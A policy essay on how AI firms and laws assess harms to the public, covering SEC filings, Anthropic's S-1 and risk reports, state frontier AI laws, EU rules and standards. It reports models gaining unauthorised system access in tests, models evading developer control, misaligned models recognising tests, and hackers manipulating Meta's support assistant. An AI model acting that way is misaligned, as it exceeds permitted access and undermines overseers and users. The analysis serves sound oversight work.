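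In November 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had already warned investors that its AI work might create risks "related to harmful content", so this type of risk counts as disclosed. In another incident that month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet mentioned no matching type of risk in its filings before or after the incident.

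| When the company disclosed the type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

This is a generous test. The researchers checked a sample of 94 incidents from the first row to see whether the company's warning described the harm. It did in 89, but in almost half of those the warning was a general statement about all the company's AI, such as Microsoft's "AI algorithms may be flawed". A stricter test would have moved incidents from the first row to the last.

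### Which harms were missing

Companies disclosed the risk type of 67% of system failures, in which an AI system makes errors, works unreliably or has a weakness that attackers can exploit. They disclosed the risk type of only four of the 169 incidents (2%) involving social system harms, the study's term for damage to the public's sources of information, large-scale disinformation and surveillance, and the concentration of power.

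Disclosure was also rarer when the harm was more widespread. Companies never disclosed the type of risk involved in 41% of the incidents that harmed individuals or organisations, 53% of those that harmed groups of people, and 78% of those that harmed society as a whole.

Allmendinger and colleagues explain this by whether victims can make the company pay. A driver injured by a faulty car can sue the manufacturer, but citizens whose news has become less reliable have nobody obvious to sue. So *s*, the share of the harm charged to the company, is substantial in the first case and close to zero in the second. Discrimination and privacy fall between the two. Victims can complain or seek compensation, and companies disclosed the type of risk for rather less than half of those incidents.

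In 42% of fraud incidents, the company involved had not disclosed fraud as a type of risk. In many of these incidents, a third party misused the company's system, for example by running deepfake advertisements on Facebook. American law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post, so the victims bore the loss.

Even when a company discloses a risk, it may say little about the people in danger. For 365 of the 951 incidents whose type a company disclosed at some point, the relevant passages described harm only to the company, through lawsuits, fines, lost revenue or a damaged reputation.

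### Comparisons within single companies

The gap may exist because companies that cause social harms are worse at reporting. To test this, the researchers compared different harms at the same company, counting only the types of harm it had disclosed before the incident.

| Company | System failures disclosed beforehand | Social system harms disclosed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 66% | 0% |
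| Meta | 61% | 4% |
| Microsoft | 60% | 0% |

Across the 13 companies that had both kinds of incident, the gap was 52 percentage points, not much smaller than the 61 points in the whole sample. Chance doesn't explain the gap either. When the researchers randomly shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents in the same year, companies appeared to have disclosed 29% of social system harms beforehand, compared with 1% in the real data.

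Amazon and Apple disclosed almost nothing of either kind. Amazon's filings had mentioned the relevant type of risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents. The 150 included one in which a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear repellent and put 24 workers in hospital. The companies' size may be the reason, since an accident that would alarm a small company's shareholders hardly affects Amazon's value. The same injuries can therefore be material at one firm and immaterial at another.

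### More disclosure, but little of it from experience

The share of incidents whose type companies never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For incidents that demeaned or stereotyped groups of people, it fell from 85% before 2024 to 3% since then, but for social system harms it barely changed, from 99% to 96%. A general reluctance to discuss AI therefore cannot explain the remaining omissions.

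Companies do not seem to have learned much from their own incidents, either. The researchers found 972 cases in which a company started disclosing a type of risk. Only 6% came within 12 months after an incident of that type at the same company. More than a quarter came in the first three months of 2024, when many companies were reporting on the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Companies apparently added the risks that others were discussing, much as insurers had relied too heavily on the standard formula instead of their own knowledge.

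When a company had already disclosed a type of risk, it usually left the passage unchanged after an incident or revised it without adding anything about that risk. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents. In April 2026, for example, hackers persuaded Meta's AI support assistant to give them control of other people's Instagram accounts. In its next quarterly filing, Meta wrote more about the dangers of AI agents but did not acknowledge the takeovers, though it filed only 13 days after they began.

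The law may encourage these omissions, because a cautious lawyer might well prefer saying nothing to admitting part of a problem. Under the main American rule against securities fraud, private investors cannot sue over a pure omission, although the SEC can still act. But a company that describes a risk as hypothetical after it has happened may be misleading investors, and Facebook paid the SEC $100 million in 2019 to settle such a charge.

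### How far the evidence reaches

The 2% figure depends partly on how finely the study divides risks. If it used the repository's seven broad domains instead of its 24 types, a warning about inaccurate chatbots would also count as a warning about damage to the public's sources of information. The undisclosed share would then be 58% for social system harms and 33% for system failures. If a warning about any AI harm counted, the shares would be 33% and 20%, so the gap would remain but be much narrower.

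The databases rely on press coverage, so they miss harms that journalists never heard of and overrepresent incidents at large companies in English-speaking countries. Five companies account for 76% of the incidents the study could match. The study did not cover private companies, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. Language models assigned the labels, but their labels closely matched a human coder's on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages.

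The study's most important gap is its lack of data on what the incidents cost. Some of the 950 undisclosed incidents may have cost the company nothing, while others may have caused losses that it chose not to disclose. Allmendinger and colleagues think the first explanation fits social system harms better, but they cannot prove it.

One can also fairly object to using SEC filings as evidence at all, because they exist to inform investors and companies have no reason to include a harm that poses no financial risk to them. Omitting such a harm is legal, as the researchers acknowledge. The study therefore shows what companies include in a report on risk to the firm when they write it for its intended purpose, not that they concealed anything they had to disclose.

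Unlike a public filing, an insurer's ORSA is written for a supervisor and is largely confidential. What the insurer writes there is less likely to be used against it in a lawsuit, so an ORSA might well reveal costly risks that a public filing would hide. But confidentiality would not lead the insurer to report harm that costs it nothing. An ORSA might omit more than a report to investors does, because it concentrates on threats to solvency. These conclusions rest on analogy, and outsiders cannot repeat the comparison with real ORSAs because they cannot read them.

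### What other studies of company reports found

Three other studies counted what companies wrote about AI without matching it to incidents. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 annual SEC filings. The share of companies that mentioned AI among their risks rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. Legal and competitive risks were the most common, and many passages were generic. About a quarter of all companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their own business, which suggests that they were thinking mainly of risks to themselves from other people's AI.

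British annual reports show the same growth. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used a language model to classify 9,821 reports from 1,362 listed companies. In 2025, 41.2% of reports mentioned a risk from AI, up from 2.8% in 2020, but only 4.3% contained what the study counted as substantive disclosure, which required a specific mechanism and concrete details such as controls or targets. The leading categories in 2025 were competition and strategy, followed by cybersecurity, though this ranking is approximate because the model and the human annotator often disagreed about a risk's category. Across the whole period, only seven reports disclosed harm that AI had already caused. The researchers reviewed by hand every passage that the model had labelled as harm.

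Both studies looked at reports written largely for shareholders, so they face the same objection as the work on incidents. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of sources, including company websites, sustainability reports and statements of AI principles. It examines the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random sample of 100 from the next 900. Even in this wider search, 32% of the top 100 acknowledged no AI risk, and none acknowledged the concentration of power or a race between developers that sacrifices safety. An earlier survey of 272 experts had ranked both among the most severe risks.

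Saeri and colleagues also compared the companies' statements with the experts' judgements of how vulnerable each sector is to a given risk and how responsible each kind of company is for addressing it. Vulnerability means how exposed a sector is to the risk and how much it would suffer. Responsibility depends partly on how much a company contributes to the harm. Among the top 100, companies were more likely to acknowledge a risk if their sector was more vulnerable to it, and each extra point on the five-point scale raised the probability by 7.4 percentage points. Responsibility made no apparent difference, which suggests that companies discuss the risks AI poses to them more readily than the harms they could cause with it.

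Of the 13 developers of general-purpose AI in the top 100, 11 acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only two acknowledged misalignment, the danger that an AI system acts against human goals or values. The sample excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not listed companies when the researchers drew it up in December 2025. The counts are also based on what companies say in public, and some may manage risks that they never mention.

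### Anthropic's warnings to investors

Anthropic has since supplied the missing example in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. Ortutay's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026) reports that risk factors fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages. SpaceX's equivalent section took 38 pages.

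A company can describe very large harms to other people in a document written for investors. Anthropic warned in its S-1 that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Anthropic also said that AI could concentrate wealth and power in ways that harm society, while almost every company in the other studies avoided the subject of concentration of power.

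The harms are still included because of their effect on the business. The table lists some of them beside the consequences Anthropic described, drawing on Ortutay, Nolan and the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*.

| Possible harm | Consequence for Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Models develop too quickly for adequate safety measures | More safety incidents, regulatory intervention and damage to its reputation and business |
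| AI agents cause harm while acting for users | Large and unpredictable legal claims |
| Misaligned models work inside the company | Damage to its safety research and weaknesses in its systems |
| AI causes a catastrophe | Losses that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover |

The last row comes unusually close to admitting the judgment-proof problem.

Anthropic was also more specific about past incidents than most companies in the Allmendinger study. According to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), the company disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals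 of their own.

Anthropic may have been this candid because it has warned about the dangers of AI for years, so silence would have looked odd. A company selling shares also has a selfish reason to list every danger, because investors who lose money will find it harder to claim that nobody warned them.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), complains that Anthropic's S-1 mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. Nolan notes that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

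But a fuller account of the danger might not have changed what an investor needed to know, because shareholders can lose no more than they invested, however large the harm.

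## Whose risks do AI laws and standards ask developers to assess?

California's main AI safety law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), concerns the danger that a highly capable model will help to kill or seriously injure dozens of people, or destroy property on a vast scale. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as damage under the law. New York and Illinois have since adopted the same definition of that danger, and the European Union requires developers to assess a wider range of harms to the public. Unlike an insurer's ORSA, which starts from what could happen to the insurer, these laws start from what a developer's models could do to other people. Technical standards are less consistent, and some still begin with the objectives of the organisation that uses them.

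### What counts as a catastrophe in three American states

SB 53, which the online archive AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage to, or loss of, property. It must also come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

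- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The victims do not have to be customers or live in California, and the definition does not mention the developer's finances. A separate clause excludes losses in the value of equity. The California State Assembly lists this exclusion among amendments that narrowed the bill. If a model escaped its developer's control and did $200 million of damage, and the developer's shares then fell by $100 billion, the damage counted would still be $200 million, a fifth of the threshold. The exclusion also applies to other companies' shares. If a cyberattack wiped out the market value of a large bank,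 pension savers could lose billions, and those losses would not count toward the threshold.

The definition includes some losses to the developer. The property need not belong to someone else, so the definition would cover a model that destroyed its own developer's $2 billion data centre, or one that killed 60 of the developer's staff. The definition in Guide 51 similarly counts harm whoever suffers it.

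More importantly, the definition covers harm that a developer might never pay for, such as a biological attack that the victims cannot trace to its model. SB 53 requires the developer to consider such a danger in advance, before anyone has to prove who caused it. The developer could still argue that raising the yearly chance of an attack from 1% to 1.1% is not "material", which the law does not define.

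New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) and Illinois's SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) repeat the definition almost word for word, including the exclusion of equity losses. The resemblance is deliberate in New York's case. The governor signed a first version in December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended law and SB 53 require identical frameworks and transparency reports, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three laws as using the same core template.

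The main duties fall on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A smaller company that passes the same computing threshold must publish basic facts about its model, such as its release date and intended uses, and report critical safety incidents, but it need not publish an assessment of catastrophic risk.

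### What developers must write, and who reads it

The state laws prescribe the content of an assessment less closely than Article 45 does for insurers. They require a large developer to publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that covers ten subjects. The framework must explain, for example, how the developer decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce that risk and how it uses outside evaluators.

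The developer's own framework therefore sets most of the details of its duty to assess. A developer that promised only crude tests would comply by running them, though anyone could read the framework and criticise it. The state laws also contain no general ban on releasing a dangerous model. If a developer's framework rules out releasing models above a certain level of danger, releasing one would break the law, but a developer with a vaguer framework would have more freedom.

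Whenever a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outsiders took part. It can remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but must normally describe what it removed and why.

A model can also do harm before its release, as in the attack on Hugging Face. The state laws therefore require the framework to cover risks from models the developer uses internally, including the risk that a model will evade the developer's oversight. Developers send summaries of these assessments to a state agency, normally every three months, and the summaries are exempt from freedom-of-information laws. In California, a developer may choose another reasonable schedule, while in New York the agency must agree to the change.

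The table compares the state laws with the EU's rules.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose loss counts | Anyone who dies, suffers serious injury or loses property | As in California | As in California | The public, including people's rights and society as a whole |
| What the developer assesses | Catastrophic risk from released models and internal use | As in California | As in California | Systemic risk in the AI Act's sense, throughout a model's life |
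| When it reports | With each new model, and every three months on internal use | As in California | As in California, plus a yearly audit | Before it puts a model on the EU market, with later updates |
| Who receives the result | The public; the Office of Emergency Services for internal use | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services for internal use | The public; the state's emergency management agency for internal use | The European AI Office |
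| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits | 2 August 2025 |

In New York, the reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises insurers. The office can write further rules, including extra reporting requirements. In California and Illinois, the reports go to agencies that deal with emergencies.

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois is the first state to require an independent audit. Each year an outside firm must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks and reports, and assess the developer's internal controls. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days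 of receiving it. The auditor checks compliance, including with the developer's own framework, but does not have to decide whether the remaining danger to the public is acceptable.

California and Illinois also protect employees who work on these risks if they report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety". An employee who feared only that the company would lose money would not meet this test.

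### The EU's wider list of harms

The EU AI Act uses "systemic risk" in a different sense from financial law, and the harms listed in its definition are harms to the public. Article 3(65), as reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, defines it as a risk that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and can spread at scale. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

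Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American laws.

Developers can comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Its safety chapter is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that signatories get more legal certainty and have less administrative work than companies that prove compliance in other ways. The experts who led the drafting assumed the duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years, many well behind the most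 advanced models.

Under the Code, a developer must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, which means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The developer must also look for other risks. The Code's examples include risks to mental health, privacy, the environment, animals and other non-human life, and democratic processes, as well as the concentration of power. The developer considers which of these its model could cause and keeps those that meet the Act's definition of systemic risk. The definition could exclude many of them. For example, a small, old model can write racist insults, so a developer might conclude that this risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities, as the definition requires.

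For each risk that remains, the developer writes scenarios, tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of the harm, the two components of risk in Guide 51. The estimate can be a number or a rating such as "moderate". The developer may also interview members of the public or consult communities about a model's effects, but the Code lists this only as one possible method.

The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable. It sets its own criteria, usually levels of capability that call for stronger safeguards, and must leave a safety margin in case its tests have missed something. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer must reduce it and repeat the assessment before proceeding. It may have to withhold a model or withdraw one from the market. The state laws have no equivalent rule.

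Before putting a model on the market, the developer sends the AI Office a report that justifies its decision and describes the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The Code determines whose losses count, but the developer makes the first judgement about how much danger the public should bear. An insurer's board also sets a risk tolerance, but it does so for risks to the insurer's own capital, while the developer sets limits on danger to people who have no vote on its board.

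### Harms that fall outside the laws

The Port Neches explosion would not have met the states' definition of a catastrophe even if a frontier model had caused it. Property damage inside and outside the plant came to about $603 million, and far fewer than 50 people were injured. The table applies the American and European rules to hypothetical harms.

| Harm | State laws | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| A model helps terrorists make a biological weapon that could kill 1,000 people | Covered | Always assessed |
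| A model acting alone breaks into a payment network and steals $600 million | Below the $1 billion threshold | Always assessed, as part of the risk of cyberattacks |
| A government uses a model to manipulate millions of voters | No deaths or property damage | Always assessed, as harmful manipulation |
| Criminals use a model to defraud 100 million people of $5 each | Below the threshold, in many separate incidents and under human direction | Depends on the developer's search for other risks |
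| A chatbot's medical advice injures 1,000 users, one at a time | No single incident | Depends on the developer's search for other risks |
| A few companies gain control of most of the economy through AI | No deaths or property damage | On the list of examples, but the developer decides whether it meets the definition |

Under SB 53, a catastrophe must result from a single incident. A thousand injuries spread over a year would therefore not qualify, even if the same fault in the model caused all of them, though the same number in one day could.

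Lawmakers had reasons for the narrow definition. A developer can test whether a model gives expert help with a biological weapon, but can hardly test whether it will concentrate economic power over the next decade. A short list also lets a safety team focus on the dangers that could kill the most people. Other laws cover some of the other risks. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts the RAISE Act with the many state AI laws and proposals that deal with bias, discrimination or deceiving consumers. Both the RAISE Act and SB 53 leave duties under other laws in place.

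Those other laws work best when a victim or a public authority can bring a claim, as eight states did in October when they sued OpenAI over medical advice. They do much less about harms spread so widely across society that no one can claim for them, which companies also tend to leave out of their reports to investors. The state laws add little for these harms, and are most useful where the harm is too large for a developer to pay for. The EU Code does better on paper, mainly because every signatory must assess manipulation.

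The rules on incidents have a similar gap. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. But loss of control over a model qualifies only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, and there is no sign that the damage came near $1 billion. It would probably qualify only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to subvert its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. California's legislators narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in harm, according to the California State Assembly.

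This is an odd choice for rare disasters, because near misses are often the only warning of them. The EU Code requires developers to consider near misses when they identify risks, and a near miss may oblige a developer to review its whole framework.

The revenue threshold also excludes some developers whose models could be dangerous. A company with $400 million in revenue would not have to publish an assessment even if its model could give expert help with a biological weapon. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies might one day pose a significant catastrophic risk, and that it might then need to pass another law. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions.

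### Standards that start from the organisation

All three state laws require developers to explain how they use national and international standards in their frameworks. The EU Code allows signatories to rely on international standards where these cover its provisions. If a standard defines risk by its effect on the company, a developer that uses it could bring that focus into a document that lawmakers intended to protect the public. The statutory definition would still apply, but the standard could influence which risks the developer's staff look for and how they rank them.

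The best-known international standard for managing AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. It sets requirements for an organisation's policies, responsibilities and procedures, and an outside body can certify that the organisation meets them. The standard combines two assessments. In the risk assessment, the organisation identifies what could help or hinder its own objectives for AI. In the impact assessment, it considers what its AI systems could do to individuals, groups and societies. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on the impact assessment.

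Suppose a company sells software that sorts a million job applications a year and wrongly rejects 4,000 people because of their age. Most of them never learn why, so the company expects only 40 to bring a claim, at an average cost of €10,000 each. A risk assessment confined to the company's finances would record a loss of €400,000, while an impact assessment would record that 4,000 people lost a fair chance of a job.

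This pairing resembles double materiality, but the two assessments are less independent of each other. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company must consider the results of the impact assessment in its risk assessment, which refers to objectives the company has chosen. If those include fair treatment of applicants, the 4,000 rejections are a serious failure. If they are mainly commercial, the company has more room to treat the rejections as a €400,000 problem, though it must still record the impact.

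The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house scientific service, argued in 2024 that existing international standards tend to protect organisations' objectives, while the AI Act needs standards about risks to individuals. This matters because once the Commission formally recognises a European standard, making it "harmonised", the law presumes that a company that follows it complies with the corresponding parts of the AI Act. If a harmonised standard focused on risks to organisations' objectives, the maker of the sorting software could obtain that presumption without properly examining what happens to applicants.

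ISO/IEC 42001 is meant to help a company organise its work on AI as a whole. This is useful, because impact assessments cannot be good unless someone is responsible for them. But a well-organised company can still sell a harmful product. The AI Act regulates products as well as organisations, so it needs a standard for deciding whether a particular product is safe enough to sell.

### The draft European standard

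*AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard from the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, known as prEN 18228, directly addresses the Joint Research Centre's criticism. It covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and its scope statement includes the sentence: "This document is not intended for managing risk faced by organizations." ISO 31000 describes its own subject in almost the same words, so the drafters have explicitly excluded what the older standard covers. An annex deals with ISO 31000 separately.

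The draft standard, prEN 18228, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, as Guide 51 does, but it covers property more narrowly. Damage to objects, data, the environment or critical infrastructure counts only when it can affect people's health, safety or rights. If AI software had caused the Port Neches explosion, the wrecked butadiene unit would count only because its destruction endangered people. But the draft also includes fundamental rights, which Guide 51's definition of harm does not mention, so the 4,000 rejected applicants would count even though they suffered no injury and lost no property.

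The company that sells the sorting software would have to identify how the software could discriminate, estimate how likely and how serious the discrimination would be, and compare the result with the criteria it had set for acceptable risk. It would then reduce the risk, assess what risk remained and monitor the software after it went on sale. The expected €400,000 in claims would not affect whether the risk to applicants was acceptable.

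But the draft does not specify acceptable levels of risk. It requires companies to set objective criteria and includes an annex on how to do this for fundamental rights. A company could still set lenient criteria, but it would have to express them in terms of harm to people, which should make the leniency easier for a regulator to see.

The standard would apply to only part of a frontier developer's work. CEN and CENELEC wrote it mainly for providers of AI systems, such as the sorting software, while the Code of Practice covers the general-purpose models that other companies use to build such systems. A developer that sells both models and systems could need to follow both documents.

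prEN 18228 was still a draft in early December 2026, and its wording may change. It went to national standards bodies for comment in May. Finland's body, SFS (2026), accepted comments until 9 July, while Germany published a bilingual version in September and accepted comments until 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have announced the result.

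If the response is positive, CEN and CENELEC may publish the standard without the usual final vote, under a temporary measure they adopted to speed up work on AI (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). They would then deal with the comments only in the next version, so a weakness in the rules on acceptable risk could remain in the first edition even if several countries had pointed it out.

A related standard on quality management, EN 18286, is further ahead. Its approval vote closed on 11 June 2026, but the catalogue entry for CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) still listed the standard as not harmonised. Completing prEN 18228 would therefore not create the presumption of compliance unless the Commission also recognised it.

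## How well do firms assess harms that they do not pay for?

Frontier AI laws define danger by what a model could do to the public, but the developer still decides how hard to look for that danger and how to describe what it finds. An insurer has much the same freedom in its ORSA but has more to lose from a mistake.

### Who loses when an assessment is too optimistic?

Suppose an insurer with own funds of €100 million estimates that a severe flood would cost it €50 million, when the true figure is €120 million. It buys too little reinsurance, and if the flood comes, it fails. The shareholders would lose their investment and the managers their jobs, so both have good reason to want an accurate estimate, although that does not guarantee that they get one, as EIOPA's reviews of ORSAs found.

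Now suppose a social media company with €10 billion in yearly revenue has a feature that keeps teenagers awake at night. An honest assessment would force the company to change the feature, which would reduce its profit by €40 million a year. Let *g* be what the company gains each year by understating the harm, *c* the yearly chance that an authority finds out and penalises it, and *F* the penalty. If only money counts, understating the harm pays when

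*g* > *cF*.

If the penalty is 6% of revenue, *F* is €600 million, and understating the harm is profitable as long as *c* is below about 6.7%. The harm to the teenagers, *H*, is not in the formula, so it affects the company's decision only if a worse harm is easier to discover or brings a larger fine. The company also gains before any fine, and if the authority takes five years to act, the managers who approved the assessment may have left.

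A company can understate the harms it causes without anyone lying. It can stop searching for them early, choose a measure that makes its product look safe, or interpret ambiguous evidence in its own favour. Its staff may do this without noticing.

There are some counterweights. Employees can object, resign or go to the authorities, and California and Illinois protect some of those who report a danger to the public. At an AI developer, the staff would also suffer in a catastrophe along with everyone else. But Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that they also stand to gain much more than outsiders from faster progress. (Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, but was writing in a personal capacity.)

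Reputation matters most to a company that sells itself as careful, since its customers and recruits would feel deceived if it turned out to be careless. But reputation only gives such a company a reason to assess harms well if outsiders can find out what it missed.

The law can also punish false statements. California's SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a company that sells shares must not mislead investors. But a lawyer can reduce the risk of liability by making a statement vaguer. If a company writes only that it considers a risk "low", it will be hard to prove it wrong. Cotra thinks AI companies' current statements about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove.

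### Platforms under the Digital Services Act

Since 2023, Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act has required online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the harm they may cause to other people. The Act calls such harms "systemic risks", a term that has two other meanings, one in financial law and one in the AI Act. Here it covers the spread of illegal content and negative effects on fundamental rights, public debate, elections, public security, public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being.

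The platform assesses the severity and probability of each risk at least once a year, and again before it launches any feature likely to have a critical effect on these risks. It has to examine what its users post and its own design, including its recommendation algorithms, advertising systems and moderation. Article 35 then requires the platform to take reasonable and effective measures against the risks it finds, which goes further than the sustainability reporting rules. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide yearly turnover.

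Every year an independent auditor checks whether the platform has complied. The platform chooses and pays the auditor, and must give it access to the relevant data and premises. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services connected with the audited matters in the previous year, and its fee must not depend on the result. It must reach "reasonable assurance", the stricter level that the EU has dropped for sustainability statements. Its opinion can be positive, positive with comments or negative. After either of the last two, the platform has a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or why it will not.

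A platform has three months after the audit to publish its assessment and the audit report. The first group of platforms assessed themselves in the summer of 2023, but the public could not read the results until about 15 months later. Platforms may remove confidential information from the published versions, but the Commission receives the complete versions, with the platform's reasons for removing anything.

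The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, an alliance of campaign and research organisations, reviewed the first published reports in March 2025. It found that platforms concentrated on the content their users post and said much less about risks from their own design. It also found little data showing that the platforms' countermeasures worked, and little sign that they had consulted the people affected. The alliance campaigns for stricter rules, so its review was unlikely to be lenient. But platforms' incentives would lead us to expect this pattern, because a platform can remove illegal posts without hurting its business, while making its recommendation algorithm less absorbing would reduce its advertising revenue.

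The case of TikTok Lite shows what can happen when the European Commission disputes an assessment. TikTok launched the app in France and Spain in April 2024, and it gave people points for watching videos and inviting friends. The Commission opened proceedings within weeks because it suspected that TikTok had not properly assessed the risk of addiction before the launch, especially for children. TikTok suspended the rewards two days later. It paid no fine, but that August it made a binding commitment to withdraw the rewards from the EU.

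In the other case, the Commission reached the preliminary view in July 2025 that the online marketplace Temu had assessed its risks inaccurately, because it relied on general information about the industry instead of details of its own marketplace. The Commission's test shoppers found that customers were very likely to come across illegal products, such as unsafe baby toys. Insurers made a similar mistake when they relied too heavily on the standard formula, but Temu had a motive to prefer general information, since a closer look at its own marketplace might have obliged it to remove goods that were selling well.

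In both cases the Commission could establish the facts without relying on the company. It could see that TikTok had launched an app, and it could buy toys. Outsiders find it much harder to check what a recommendation algorithm does to public debate, though the Act gives approved researchers a right to request platform data for this purpose.

### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Frontier developers publish less about their models than platforms must tell the Commission about their services, and officials cannot use test purchases to check what happens inside a research laboratory, as they can with an online marketplace. Anthropic's reports are the most useful test so far of how well developers assess harms they do not pay for, because METR has reviewed them repeatedly.

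The first of them, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), covers all the company's activities, including models that only its own staff use. It implements the company's own safety policy and uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, while separate documents use the statutory definition in SB 53. It estimates both the risk that Anthropic adds to what other developers already cause and the risk if every developer behaved as Anthropic does. It therefore assesses harm to the world and barely covers the company's finances.

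Anthropic judged that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test", because continuing kept the company in a position to do beneficial things. This may be correct, but Anthropic was deciding on the public's behalf that the danger was worth it, and it had an incentive to reach that conclusion because it benefits from continuing.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has three main subjects, which are misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. Cyberattacks are not a main subject. The argument about misalignment consists of eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the company's safeguards would probably stop a misaligned model. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than it believes. The report includes a review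 of the assessment by Claude, the product being assessed.

The report, which Anthropic published on 14 August, covers the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its next models attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. The company also disclosed that the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run on 133 million chats with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026.

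A company that just minimised its reported harms would not have mentioned the filters. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the 186-page document, credits Anthropic with revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose. But this praise depends on Anthropic not having silently left out the worst, which no reader of the report could check.

### The public version and the private version

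METR (2026) had already found weaknesses in the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. That section covers the risk that AI speeds up technical progress, especially in AI itself, beyond people's ability to manage the consequences. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, which METR thought was too small, with questions too crude to show much about risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which made the result look slightly more reassuring. METR agreed that the risk was very low because of evidence that had appeared since the report, but it would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone.

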